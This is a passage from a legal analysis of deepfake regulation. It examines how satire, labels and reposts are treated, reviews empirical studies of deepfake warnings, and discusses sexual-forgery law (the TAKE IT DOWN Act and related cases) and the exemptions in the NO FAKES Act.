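Reposting is harder because it separates the clip from its context. Under an intent standard, Kohls would not lose protection because of Musk's repost, and Musk's own protection would depend on what he meant by sharing the video. A reasonable-viewer standard can treat the two posts differently because only Kohls's had the title. The Eighth Circuit drew a similar distinction in its Minnesota standing ruling, between Kohls's labeled video and Mary Franson's unlabeled repost. Someone who reposts a clip believing it is real does not intend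 a joke, so under an intent standard alone they would have a weaker defense than the person who made it, which is one reason to keep a separate knowledge requirement.

A satirist always knows that the event never happened, so on a literal reading of "knowledge of falsity" every satirist has actual malice. In *New Times v. Isaacks* (2004), a judge and a prosecutor sued over a newspaper's spoof about a six-year-old jailed for a book report. The Texas Supreme Court asked whether the publisher knew, or recklessly ignored the risk, that readers could reasonably take the article as fact. A deepfake statute could similarly make a speaker liable only if a reasonable viewer would believe the clip and the speaker knew or recklessly ignored that. This would protect a satirist whose joke was unexpectedly taken as fact, but a faker who added the word "parody" in tiny letters would still be liable.

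Even the combined test would be hard to apply to some political videos. KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* (2026) describes a deepfake that the official Senate Republicans account posted on X, in which a synthetic James Talarico, the Democratic Senate nominee in Texas, read old tweets aloud. If a politician wrote the words, a viewer who takes such a video for real is wrong about the recording but not about the words. Whether that mistake matters depends on how much the synthetic delivery adds, for example through a sneer or a laugh.

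### How often people believe satire

The best data on satire cover written news, and they suggest that most people are not fooled most of the time. *Comparing beliefs in falsehoods based on satiric and non-satiric news* (Poulsen, Bond and Garrett, 2023) analyzed a panel of 480 people surveyed every two weeks for six months in 2019. It covered 120 political falsehoods that were spreading on Facebook, 48 of which came from satire. On average, 7 percent of participants called a satirical claim "definitely true", compared with 9 percent for the other falsehoods. In a separate study by the same team, about 4 percent of participants, probably to support their own party, said the same of claims that the researchers had made up. The average for satire is only slightly higher.

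Some individual claims were believed much more widely. The Babylon Bee had published a spoof headline about Representative Ilhan Omar and Israel, and 20 percent of Republicans, compared with 7 percent of Democrats, rated as definitely true the claim that she had called being Jewish an inherently hostile act. Belief also rose with a story's popularity. Once a satirical story had around 50,000 likes, shares and comments, people no longer doubted it more than other falsehoods.

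The panel members saw plain restatements of the claims, without the joke, the picture or the source. The figures therefore measure how far satirical claims spread as fact, including through people who never saw the original. They don't measure how many readers missed the joke, so they are more relevant to reposting than to deadpan humor.

Viewers seem to do worse with video. Utah Valley University's *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security Phase II* (2026) found that only 16.4 percent of participants correctly identified a deepfake after watching it, and 58.7 percent were convinced that synthetic videos were real. People who said they knew a lot about deepfakes were no better at spotting them. If most viewers cannot recognize a deepfake from the picture, a court that applied the reasonable-viewer standard to the picture alone would leave satirists with very little protection, so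 courts also have to consider the channel, the title and the script.

### Whether warnings work

There is some evidence that labels help people recognize satire. Garrett, Bond and Poulsen (2019) compared several kinds of warning on articles and found a "satire" label uniquely effective. Readers were less likely to believe or share the labeled stories, and they said they valued the warning. They also found the source less credible, which may matter more to a satirical magazine with serious points to make than to a comedian.

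Deepfake warnings are less effective. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, ran three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants. In the first two, people watched a one-minute video of a fictional local official, apparently filmed secretly in a bar, admitting that he had taken a bribe. The third used a video of a vegan influencer confessing that she had eaten meat. Some participants first read that the video had been "identified and flagged" as a deepfake. Others read only a general reminder that deepfakes exist, or received no warning. In the first two experiments, a control group watched a version in which slot machine noise covered the incriminating words.

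The table shows the percentage of participants who judged the person guilty and gave the video as a reason.

| Experiment | Control | Deepfake, no warning | Deepfake, general warning | Deepfake, specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (bribe) | 12.0 | not tested | not tested | 53.3 |
| 2 (bribe) | 10.4 | 86.5 | 62.5 | 47.1 |
| 3 (meat) | not tested | 87.5 | not tested | 56.0 |

The specific warning reduced the video's influence considerably, but about half of the people who received it still relied on the video. Some of them didn't believe the warning, but others did. In the first experiment, 52 of the people who received the specific warning said afterward that they thought the video was fake, and 28 of those 52 still judged the official guilty because of the video.

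These results may overstate the problem for satire. The people in the videos were fictional, and participants had almost no other information about them, so some may have answered as they would about a character in a film. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that the framing of the task could explain part of the effect. Viewers of the Harris parody, by contrast, already knew a great deal about Harris, and the video included jokes.

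A larger study, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), had a similar result in two experiments with 1,250 British participants each. In the deepfake, a witness accused a fictional politician of a hit-and-run. A warning lowered participants' ratings of his guilt, but they still rated him guiltier than people who had never seen the video did. The warning appeared alone on the screen for at least five seconds, so an ordinary label on a social media post would probably have less effect.

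A deepfake can also damage a politician's reputation when viewers doubt it. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes experiments by Michael Hameleers and colleagues with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. One deepfake showed Nancy Pelosi sympathizing with the Capitol rioters. Viewers found it far less believable than genuine footage but still thought less of her. Fact-checks made them more skeptical of the video but did not restore her reputation, though the damage had largely faded by the end of the week.

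Courts should distinguish satire that lowers people's opinion of a politician from satire that gives them false beliefs about one. Nast's cartoons damaged Tweed without deceiving anyone about what he had done, and *Hustler* protects that kind of influence. A state that wants to restrict satire needs evidence that it leaves people believing something false. *Beyond Credibility* (Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler, 2025) comes closer to providing that evidence. In the study, 802 Austrians were shown different versions of a video of Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. The deepfake version caused a false belief about her even though viewers rated it low in credibility.

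### Labels and compelled speech

The case for a mandatory label is that it leaves the satire available and gives viewers the information that Hustler's readers already had. Most state laws on political deepfakes exempt material that carries a disclosure, according to KSL. A satirist who adds a label also does not have to predict what a jury will think a reasonable viewer would believe.

The objection to requiring a disclaimer is that the government would be writing part of the satire. Hustler printed a disclaimer, but it chose the wording and put it in small print. Mendez held that a compelled notice on noncommercial speech must pass strict scrutiny even if the notice is accurate. He relied on a Supreme Court decision that struck down required disclosures by charity fundraisers, and added that speakers are presumed to know best what they want to say and how to say it.

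Whether a disclaimer ruins a parody is partly a factual question, and researchers have begun to test it. Lu and Yuan (2024), in *I know it's a deepfake*, showed 2,808 Americans deepfake parodies of politicians taking opposing positions on climate change. An AI disclaimer before the video changed how well viewers understood it and whether they recognized it as parody, and both were associated with how much they enjoyed it. A court could reasonably ask a state for similar evidence on the exact label its statute requires.

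The experiments on warnings create problems for both sides. A state that defends a label has to justify burdening satirists with a measure that leaves many viewers influenced. But Mendez struck down California's ban partly because fact-checking and user notes could be used instead, and those corrections are likely to have similar limits. A state could use Clark and Lewandowsky's results to argue that corrections are inadequate and a ban is necessary. That argument would be much stronger for a fabricated confession than for a parody, because the experiments did not test jokes.

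### Labels outside the video

A label can be invisible to viewers. California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, requires large AI companies to embed hidden data in the images, video and audio their systems generate. The data identify the company, the system and the time of creation. Users can choose whether to add a visible mark. A hidden label does not change the joke, so it avoids most of Mendez's objection. But ordinary viewers will not see the information unless a platform reads and displays it, and a screen recording may not preserve it. Hidden data that named the user would create a different problem, because the Supreme Court protected anonymous campaign leaflets in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995).

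Platforms can also display a notice beside or below the video. The First Amendment does not restrict a platform that does this voluntarily, because the notice is its own speech. If a state orders the notice, the platform has the compelled speech claim instead of the satirist, and that claim may be strong. The Ninth Circuit ruled in 2024 that California probably could not force social media companies to report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech and disinformation. AB 2655, the companion to AB 2839, required large platforms to label some election deepfakes and remove others. Mendez struck it down under Section 230, the federal statute that protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so he did not have to decide the free speech question.

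A notice beside the video can still spoil a deadpan joke if viewers read it first. Showing it only after the video ends, or only when someone taps an icon, would preserve the joke, but fewer people would see the notice. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) argues that a label's value depends on whether users notice, understand and correctly interpret it. It also warns that false labels can lead platforms to demote or remove material, and that errors may be more common in some languages and forms of expression than in others. When Clark and Lewandowsky falsely labeled the genuine bribe video a deepfake, the percentage of viewers who judged the official guilty because of the video fell from 89.7 to 65.8.

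Platform notices have an advantage over a satirist's own disclaimer because they can follow a video when other people share it. A platform that recognized copies of the Harris parody could have attached a notice to Musk's post as well as to Kohls's.

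## Why are sexual deepfakes easier to prohibit?

Legislatures can prohibit sexual deepfakes more easily than political ones because a sexual deepfake injures an identifiable person and usually adds nothing to public debate. The highest courts of Vermont, Illinois and Minnesota have upheld laws against sharing real intimate images without consent. But those courts relied heavily on privacy, and a fabricated image reveals no private fact, so laws on sexual deepfakes need a partly different justification.

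### Real images shared without consent

In *Vermont v. VanBuren* (2019), a woman had sent nude pictures of herself to a man by private message. Rebekah VanBuren, who described herself as his girlfriend, got into his Facebook account without permission, posted the pictures publicly and tagged the woman in them. VanBuren later asked a police officer whether he thought the woman had "learned her lesson".

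Vermont's Supreme Court upheld the statute under strict scrutiny, declining to treat the pictures as obscenity or to create a new unprotected category for extreme invasions of privacy. The images had no connection to any public issue, and victims of such postings lose jobs, face harassment and sometimes kill themselves. The court also noted that nobody thinks it unconstitutional to punish a doctor for disclosing a patient's records. The statute was narrow. It covered only precisely defined nudity or sexual conduct, required an intent to harm or to profit, and excluded matters of public concern. VanBuren still won her case because the state had not shown that the woman could reasonably expect the man, with whom she was not in a relationship, to keep the pictures private.

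In *People v. Austin* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld the state's law against sharing private sexual images without consent. The defendant had written to family and friends to give her side of a breakup, and attached sexual images of a woman her former partner had been exchanging messages with. The court applied intermediate scrutiny, which is easier for a law to pass than strict scrutiny, for two independent reasons. It considered the law content-neutral, because guilt depended on how the sender had obtained the image and whether the person in it had agreed to its distribution. It also held that the law regulated a purely private matter, on which speech has less protection.

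Michael Casillas used a former girlfriend's password to get into her online accounts, found a video of her having sex with another man, and sent it to 44 people. The Minnesota Court of Appeals struck down the law he was convicted under because it did not require an intent to harm and applied to people who merely should have known that the person shown had not consented. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), the Minnesota Supreme Court reversed. It found that the state had a compelling interest in protecting citizens' health and safety, and that the law's definitions and seven exemptions made it narrow enough to survive strict scrutiny.

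Both strict scrutiny rulings came before *Paxton*, whose allowance for traditional, widespread laws may help states defend these statutes. Intimate-image laws are widespread. The Minnesota court counted similar ones in 46 other states. But New Jersey passed the first only in 2004, so a state would have to trace the tradition through older privacy law.

### What changes when the image is fake

A student who turns a classmate's public profile picture into a realistic fake nude and posts it has not obtained a private image from anyone. The Illinois court's first reason for intermediate scrutiny therefore does not apply, because a law against this conduct depends on what the picture shows. The Vermont court's comparison with medical records does not apply either, since the student has disclosed nothing true about his classmate. The older statutes may not cover him. The Illinois law in *Austin*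 required that the sender had obtained the image in circumstances where a reasonable person would know it was to remain private.

The Illinois court's second reason does apply to deepfakes, because a fake nude of a student is as remote from public debate as a real one. Much of the evidence of harm applies too. An employer who finds the picture in a search may not know it is fake, and the student may be humiliated even if everyone does know. It is also just as easy to ask for consent.

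One objection to the older laws is weaker against deepfake laws. Justice Skoglund, dissenting in *VanBuren*, saw no compelling state interest in "protecting people from their own folly", meaning their decision to send explicit pictures of themselves. The classmate in this example only had her photograph taken. Skoglund's other objection, that lawmakers could rely on civil suits, applies equally to fakes. The majority answered that large damage awards can deter speakers as much as criminal charges do, and that defendants have more procedural protection in criminal court.

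A state also gains an argument when the image is false. The Supreme Court strongly protects truthful information on matters of public significance, and someone who shares a real image can at least invoke that tradition. A law against knowing falsehoods that injure a particular person also fits Justice Breyer's approach in *Alvarez*. But this argument works only if viewers might believe the fake, and many people post sexual deepfakes openly as fakes. TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) reported that the Justice Department seized websites in June 2026 that published forged nude images of famous women. A visitor to a site full of such images has little reason to think any of them is real.

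### Other grounds for a ban

Obscenity law is the state's easiest route when it applies, because the First Amendment does not protect publishing obscene material. Explicit deepfakes of sexual acts will often qualify as obscene, but a simple fake nude may not. The Minnesota court noted that a husband who shares a picture of his wife breastfeeding, against her wishes, has not shared anything obscene. The Vermont court observed that obscenity law protects the sensibilities of people who see the material, whereas a law on intimate images protects the person shown.

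Defamation law applies to a realistic fake that viewers mistake for a real recording. The claim fails if the post is clearly labeled as fake, even though the label may do nothing to relieve the victim's distress. The victim must also find an anonymous poster, pay for a lawsuit and collect from someone who may have no money.

A state could instead argue that sexual deepfakes violate the victim's dignity. This describes the injury well and applies even to fakes that are labeled, but American courts have been wary of restricting speech to protect dignity. The Supreme Court protected *Hustler*'s parody of Jerry Falwell despite the injury to his dignity. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), it ruled that the First Amendment barred a jury's award to a dead soldier's father against a church that had picketed near the funeral with hateful signs. Both rulings concerned speech about public figures or public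 issues. A dignity argument would have a better chance in a case about a private person, such as a classmate, but a law based on dignity alone would have no obvious limit that excluded insulting cartoons.

Integrity of identity is a narrower idea. On this view, making a sexual deepfake is wrong because it takes over someone's body and sexual life without consent, whether or not viewers are deceived. The Vermont court came close to this when it described the state's interest as protecting the "privacy, safety, and integrity of the victim". The idea explains why a deepfake's legality should depend on consent and not on whether it is labeled as fake. Its weakness is that filmmakers may already portray real people without permission, including in love scenes performed by actors. To avoid restricting such films, a law needs to cover only realistic depictions that viewers would take to show the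 person's own body. It also needs an exclusion for matters of public concern.

Protecting the integrity of a person's identity seems the best justification for laws that cover even labeled fakes, and the evidence of harm from the cases on real images supports it. The Supreme Court has not adopted this justification, so prosecutors will probably begin with cases in which the fake is also obscene, defamatory or part of a campaign of threats.

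### The federal offense

Congress similarly shifted its justification in the TAKE IT DOWN Act (2025). For a real image of an adult, prosecutors must prove that the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy when the image was obtained or created. For a "digital forgery", they must instead prove lack of consent. The Act defines a digital forgery as an intimate depiction of an identifiable person, made or altered using technology, that a reasonable person viewing it as a whole could not distinguish from an authentic one.

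To convict someone over a forgery of an adult, prosecutors must prove that:

1. the defendant used an online service to knowingly publish the forgery
2. the person depicted did not consent to its publication
3. that person had not voluntarily exposed what it depicts in a public or commercial setting
4. what it depicts is not a matter of public concern
5. the defendant intended the publication to cause harm, or it did cause harm, including psychological, financial or reputational harm

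The maximum penalty is two years in prison. Threatening to publish a forgery of an adult in order to intimidate, coerce, extort or cause mental distress carries up to 18 months. Agreeing to the creation of an image does not count as agreeing to its publication.

Several of these elements leave room for dispute. A defendant might argue that a large "AI-generated" mark across a picture makes it distinguishable from an authentic one when viewed as a whole. If courts accept that, the offense will not cover the openly fake material for which the integrity argument matters most. The exclusion for voluntary exposure makes sense for a real photograph, but an actress who has appeared nude in a film has not voluntarily exposed what an invented scene shows, and a court should not treat her earlier work as permission. The harm element is broader than Vermont's, since a publisher can be guilty without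 intending harm. The Minnesota decision in *Casillas* supports that choice by Congress, because the law in that case did not make intent to harm part of the basic offense either.

The word "knowingly" may not cover someone who reposts a forgery believing it is real. The Vermont court read its statute to require knowledge of both the disclosure and the lack of consent, and a federal court could read this one the same way.

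The federal offense protects speech mainly by excluding matters of public concern. The Congressional Research Service notes in *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* that speech on such matters generally has more First Amendment protection than speech on private ones. In *Snyder*, the Supreme Court defined speech on matters of public concern as anything fairly related to a political, social or other concern of the community, or of legitimate news interest, however inappropriate or controversial it may be, but admitted that the boundaries were not well defined. Because a lack of public concern is an element of the federal offense, the government must prove it beyond a reasonable doubt, so a satirist does not have to prove public concern as a defense.

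The Act's written exceptions help satirists much less. They cover authorized law enforcement and intelligence work, and good-faith disclosures for legal proceedings, medicine, science or education. They also protect people who report unlawful content, seek help after receiving an image, try to assist the person depicted, or publish images of themselves. None mentions news, satire or art. A journalist who reproduced a forgery to expose its maker might rely on the clause about reporting unlawful content, but blurring the image would be safer. In *Casillas*, the court praised the Minnesota law for exempting matters of public interest and images from commercial settings. The federal Act addresses similar concerns through the elements of the offense.

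The rules for minors are stricter. Prosecutors must prove that the publisher intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse or gratify someone's sexual desire, but they do not have to prove lack of consent, harm or the absence of public concern. The maximum prison term is three years for publication and 30 months for a threat involving a forgery. The Act leaves child pornography and obscene images of child sexual abuse to older federal statutes, so its rules for minors matter most for a fake nude that humiliates a teenager but does not meet the definitions in those statutes.

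Critics objected to the Act before anyone was sentenced under it. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), a post on law professor Eric Goldman's blog, criticizes Congress for passing it with minimal debate despite serious First Amendment and due process concerns. Senator Cory Booker had held up the bill in 2024 over its vague language and overbroad criminal penalties, and won modest changes. The Act's 48-hour removal rule for platforms raises separate problems.

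### Prosecutions and private suits

*First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reports that James Strahler received 15 years in prison, the first sentence in a case under the Act. His crimes involved real and AI-generated sexual images and threats of violence against numerous victims. The Act's own maximums are far lower, so the sentence must reflect more than a single forgery. The case is a poor test of the law's limits because true threats have no First Amendment protection. A better test would be prosecuting someone who posted one labeled fake of an adult and made no threats.

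Victims' own right to sue is less certain because the Act does not expressly provide one. A 2022 federal law allows civil suits over real intimate images, but whether it covers forgeries is unsettled, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*. A court might infer from the Act's separate offenses that Congress considers forgeries distinct from real images, or it might find them covered because the Act defines a forgery as a kind of "intimate visual depiction". Senators introduced the DEFIANCE Act in 2024 to give people depicted in sexual forgeries an express right to sue in federal court. The First Amendment also limits civil remedies. In *Casillas*, the court relied on *New York Times v. Sullivan* for the rule that a state cannot do through civil law what the Constitution bars it from doing through criminal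 law.

### Fabricated images of children

Since *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court has treated sexual images of children as a separate category of unprotected speech, whether or not they are obscene. Its main reason was that producing them abuses real children and each copy is a permanent record of the abuse. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Court let states punish people for possessing such images even at home.

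Computer-made images of children who do not exist lack that connection to abuse. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Court struck down a federal ban on images that merely appeared to show minors. It rejected the government's arguments that offenders might use such images to seduce children and that the images encourage abuse, help sustain the market for images of real children, and make it harder to prosecute people who use real children.

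In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court did not rule on images made by altering an innocent picture of a real child to make the child appear to be engaged in sex, but it said that such images "implicate the interests of real children". In *United States v. Anderson* (2014), the Eighth Circuit upheld a conviction over pictures that placed a real girl's face on images of adults having sex. It applied strict scrutiny and found a compelling interest in protecting her. The ruling is a useful precedent for laws on sexual deepfakes generally, since nobody had abused her to make the pictures. However, the interest in protecting minors is especially strong, and a court might not extend the ruling to adults.

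After *Ashcroft*, Congress passed a narrower law against obscene images of minors, including minors who do not exist. Prosecutors accused Steven Anderegg of using an image generator to make realistic sexual images of young children and sending some to a minor. They conceded that no image in the charges showed an actual child. In *United States v. Anderegg*, decided on August 25, 2026, the Seventh Circuit ruled that the government could not use the law's ban on possession to prosecute him for having the images at home. It relied on *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), which protects the private possession of obscene material in the home, and found that the government was repeating the arguments the Supreme Court had rejected in *Ashcroft*.

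Anderegg still faces charges of producing the images, distributing them and transferring them to a minor. His victory on the possession charge would not help someone who received such material from others. In *United States v. Seaton* (2025), the Eighth Circuit rejected a challenge by a man convicted of receiving obscene anime images of children, because obscenity is unprotected whether the children are real or fictional. *Anderegg* also does not protect images of actual children. In September 2026, federal prosecutors in Utah obtained a five-year sentence for a man whose phone contained digitally altered child sexual abuse material, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Washington County Man Sentenced to Five Years' Imprisonment* (2026).

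Two of the three judges in *Anderegg* asked the Supreme Court for guidance because generated images have become almost impossible to distinguish from photographs of real abuse. Justice Thomas had suggested in 2002 that the government might have a compelling interest in a narrow ban if technology ever made it impossible to prove cases involving real children. Prosecutors who rely on his argument will need evidence that such cases are failing.

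*Anderegg* leaves open whether someone may privately keep a fake nude of an adult coworker. The question doesn't arise under the federal Act, which punishes publication and threats to publish. A state that punishes creation or possession alone would have to show that an image nobody else has seen injures the coworker. That is much harder to show than harm from publication, though her interest in her own identity gives the state an argument that was missing in Anderegg's case.

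### A sexual caricature of a president

In July 2025, two months after Donald Trump signed the Act, the television comedy *South Park* showed a lifelike synthetic Trump walking naked through a desert, with talking genitals. Months earlier, Trump had told Congress he planned to use the bill for himself.

The *South Park* scene is not a crime under the federal Act, because no reasonable viewer would take it for an authentic recording. The same is true of a drawing of a naked president. A video like the one shown on screens at the federal housing department in February 2025, in which a synthetic Trump kissed Elon Musk's feet, is not a crime either, because it has none of the nudity or sexual acts the definition requires.

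A seamless fake of the president having sex with a foreign ruler, posted to mock a treaty, is a harder case. It meets the definition, the president did not consent, and it may harm his reputation. Only the public concern element clearly protects the satirist from prison, and the prosecutors who decide whether to bring the case work for the president.

| Law | Obvious caricature | Seamless fake made to mock a treaty |
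|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Spared, because it looks fake | Reached only if prosecutors disprove public concern |
| Vermont's law in *VanBuren* | Spared as a matter of public concern | Probably spared for the same reason |
| Illinois's law in *Austin* | Spared, because nobody obtained a private image | Probably spared for the same reason |
| A state law requiring only realism, an identifiable person and foreseeable harm | Spared | Reached, unless a court finds the law invalid as applied |
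| Minnesota's election deepfake law | Spared | Reached shortly before an election, if the president is a candidate |
| Defamation | Spared | Reached if viewers believe it and the president proves actual malice |
| Obscenity | Probably spared for its political value | Probably spared, though explicit detail adds risk |

A court should protect the treaty video, at least if its context makes the point clear. When the subject is a president's conduct in office, satirists should be free to choose a realistic video, even though the Act's focus on realism lets them make the same joke with a cartoon or a visibly absurd video.

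A fake of a politician should not count as a matter of public concern merely because the politician is famous. In *Snyder*, the Court looked at the content, form and context of speech to decide whether it was of public concern. If someone posts a pornographic fake of a state legislator with no comment on anything she has done, its subject is her body, even though people click on it because of her office. The Act should apply to that image as it would to a fake of the classmate.

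## What do the exemptions in digital replica laws say?

Digital replica laws rely on exemptions more than laws on election or sexual deepfakes do, because they start with a much broader ban. The NO FAKES Act, the national replica bill now before the Senate, would let people sue over nearly any realistic computer-generated version of their face or voice published without permission. They would not have to prove that the replica deceived anyone, made money or caused harm. Satirists, documentary makers and news programs would therefore usually need an exemption.

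The bill's lead sponsors are Chris Coons, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican. Senators introduced the current version on May 20, 2026. On June 24, the Judiciary Committee sent the full Senate an amended text, the U.S. Senate's *Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe Act of 2026* (2026).

### What counts as a digital replica

The bill defines a digital replica as a "newly created, computer-generated, highly realistic electronic representation" that is readily identifiable as a person's voice or visual likeness. The replica must either appear in a recording or image in which the person never performed, or alter a real performance so much that its fundamental character changes. Remixing and remastering with the copyright owner's permission do not count. The definition covers everyone, famous or not, living or dead, although the right ends ten years after death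 unless the heirs renew it and keep using the likeness publicly.

The NO FAKES Act would cover a realistic likeness even in an implausible event, whereas the TAKE IT DOWN Act covers only depictions that look authentic as a whole. A photorealistic clip of Thomas Massie riding a dinosaur through the Capitol would fool nobody, but it would probably be a digital replica under the NO FAKES Act because his face is realistic and easy to identify. Absurdity is a good defense to defamation, but under the NO FAKES Act it would help only by showing that the clip was satire. A hand-drawn cartoon of the same scene would need no exemption because the likeness would not be realistic.

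Two other limits narrow the bill before its exemptions apply. It covers making a replica available to the public, so a person who makes one and keeps it private is not liable. An ordinary user must also know that the material is an unauthorized replica, or deliberately avoid finding out, so a person who shares a deepfake believing it is real is not liable either. This protects honest sharers better than Minnesota's election law does.

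The committee added a limit for purely coincidental resemblance, which applies only if the person has no public recognition or their likeness has no commercial value. A company whose AI voice happened to sound like an unknown schoolteacher could rely on this limit. If the voice sounded like a famous broadcaster, coincidence would not be enough, though the company might still argue that it had not known of the resemblance.

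### The exclusions in the NO FAKES Act

The first of the bill's exemptions, which it calls "exclusions", covers news. A replica is lawful in a "bona fide news, public affairs, or sports broadcast or account" if it is the subject of the report or materially relevant to that subject. This clearly protects a station that airs a deepfake to expose it. It may also protect a station that uses a replica of a senator to reenact a closed meeting, and the clause does not require the station to tell viewers that the scene is a replica. The words "bona fide" should keep a fake news site that invents a confession from using the exemption, but they are less useful against a partisan outlet that sincerely believes its reenactment is accurate.

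The next exclusion covers replicas that portray people as themselves in documentaries and in works of history or biography, even with "some degree of fictionalization". It would have protected *Feud* if FX had used a replica of Olivia de Havilland instead of hiring Catherine Zeta-Jones. It would not protect the thriller in which a dead actor plays a detective, because he is not playing himself. Other films are harder to classify. *Forrest Gump* (1994) used altered archival footage in which John F. Kennedy appeared to talk with the fictional hero. A studio that did the same with a recent president would have to argue that a comic fantasy portrays him in a "historical" manner, or that his appearance was too brief to matter.

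The documentary exclusion does not apply if the replica creates a false impression that the work is an authentic recording in which the person took part. This could matter for a film like *Roadrunner* (2021), a documentary about the late chef Anthony Bourdain. Its director used an AI version of Bourdain's voice to speak a few lines that Bourdain had written. The film did not disclose this, and audiences reasonably assumed that they were hearing a recording. Under the bill, Bourdain's heirs could argue that the exclusion does not cover the film. The director could answer that the clause applies only if "the work" gives a false impression, and the work was a documentary full of genuine footage. The bill does not specify whether a court should judge the whole film or only the synthetic lines.

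The exclusion also does not apply when a biographical film's soundtrack includes a musical recording with a replica of a singer's voice, unless the First Amendment protects the use. The filmmaker could replicate the singer's voice for conversations without permission, but would need permission or a First Amendment argument to replicate it for her songs.

The important exclusion for satirists covers "bona fide commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire, or parody", as long as the use of the replica is "consistent with the public interest". A court could read that condition as a recognition that satire in general benefits the public, or as a test that each joke must pass. The second reading would invite judges to decide which satire deserved protection, which the Supreme Court refused to do in *Hustler v. Falwell* when it rejected "outrageousness" as a standard for liability. A court that wanted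 to avoid a constitutional problem would choose the first reading.

"Bona fide" means in good faith, so protection under the clause seems to depend on the speaker's intent rather than on how a reasonable viewer would understand the work. That standard favors deadpan humor, but it requires courts to determine what the speaker meant.

The bill's exclusions do not cover entertainment as such. *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*, a note on the bill by the consultancy Cogent Strategies, gives a fake Drake and The Weeknd song as an example of what the bill is meant to stop. A convincing imitation without any commentary would not be excluded, nor would a fan's tribute in the same voices.

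The remaining exclusions cover uses that are "fleeting or negligible", such as a face in a crowd scene, and advertisements for works that the other exclusions protect, if the replica is relevant to the subject of the work. A trailer for a biography could show the replica, but the biography's maker could not use it to advertise an unrelated product.

### Satire and reposts

The bill as introduced exempted replicas "produced or used" for news or satire. The committee deleted "produced or", so the exemptions now depend on how each person uses the replica.

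The change matters most when someone reposts satire. Suppose a person posts a satirical clip as genuine footage, knowing it is fake. Under the introduced text, that person could argue that the clip was exempt because its maker had produced it as satire. Under the committee's text, the reposter needs an exclusion of their own. The change also protects satirists, because someone else's deceptive repost does not alter the satirist's own use. In the case of the Harris parody, Christopher Kohls's labeled post would be judged separately from Elon Musk's unlabeled one.

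An excerpt from a biographical film could lose the film's protection in the same way. If someone took a synthetic speech from the film and posted it as a historical recording, the post would create the false impression even though the film did not. That person would be liable rather than the studio.

### Sexual content

None of the exclusions applies if the replica depicts sexually explicit conduct. The bill uses the definition of that term in federal child exploitation law, which covers real or simulated sexual acts and the "lascivious exhibition" of the genitals or pubic area. Nudity alone does not always meet this definition. The *South Park* scene probably does not, because a cartoonish joke about a president's anatomy is hard to describe as lascivious.

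The realistic sex video that mocks a president's treaty meets the definition. The NO FAKES Act lacks the public concern element that protects such a video under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and its satire exclusion would not apply. The president could therefore sue over a video that prosecutors could not successfully prosecute, and the satirist would have to rely directly on the First Amendment.

Congress could fix this by copying the public concern element from the criminal statute into the sexual content clause. That change would not help people who make pornographic fakes of classmates or actresses. The current clause is simpler to apply and leads to the right result for nearly all sexual deepfakes, but it treats a rare political work the same way as the common abuse.

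### The cost of relying on an exclusion

A person who publishes an unauthorized replica would owe at least $5,000 for each work, and a company other than an online service would owe at least $25,000. The injured person could instead recover actual damages plus the publisher's profits, if that total were higher. Courts could also order the replica's removal and, for some willful violations, award punitive damages.

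Legal fees may worry a satirist more than damages. A plaintiff who wins automatically recovers reasonable attorney's fees, but a defendant who wins recovers them only if the suit was not brought in good faith. A comedian could therefore prove that a clip was satire and still have to pay their own legal fees, if the singer who sued had sincerely misunderstood it.

The bill also leaves unclear who has to prove that an exclusion applies. One clause treats an excluded use as outside the prohibited activity, which suggests that the plaintiff must show that no exclusion applies. But the rules for contesting a takedown mention exclusions alongside "any other valid legal defense", and defendants normally have to prove their defenses. The Supreme Court's reasoning in *Paxton* favors placing the burden on the plaintiff, and one added sentence in the bill would settle the question.

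### Tennessee, New York and California

Tennessee's ELVIS Act (Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security), which took effect in July 2024, was the first state law aimed at AI voice cloning. It added voices to the state's older likeness law and made people liable for knowingly publishing someone's voice or likeness without authorization, even outside advertising. The act's definition of voice includes simulations, however they are produced, so a comedian who does a live impression of Dolly Parton needs an exemption in Tennessee. The comedian would not need one under the federal bill, which covers only computer-generated replicas.

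The Tennessee exemptions are much like those in the federal bill. They cover news, public affairs and sports; comment, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody; fleeting or incidental uses; and advertisements for exempt works. They also cover depictions of people as themselves in any audiovisual work, not only documentaries and biographies, which would include a recent president in a film like *Forrest Gump*. This last exemption is lost only if the maker intended to create a false impression of authenticity and succeeded. Under the federal bill, it is lost if the replica creates that impression, whatever the maker intended, so a documentary maker who misled viewers by accident would be safer under Tennessee's law.

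But Tennessee exempts the listed uses only to the extent that the First Amendment protects them, so a parody that the Constitution does not protect is not exempt, even though parody is on the list. A defendant whose work is protected but not on the list must rely on the First Amendment itself.

California and New York have separate rules for the living and the dead. California's main statute on living people covers the use of their identity on products or in advertising, and it exempts news, sports broadcasts and political campaigns. Its 2024 law on replicas of the dead covers films and recordings. That law has a list of exemptions close to the federal one and, as in Tennessee, requires that any false impression be intended. New York's sections 50 and 51, on the living, have no such list because courts created the protection for newsworthy uses. Section 50-f, on the dead, exempts satire and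 biographical works regardless of their degree of fictionalization, which is broader than the federal wording, "some degree".

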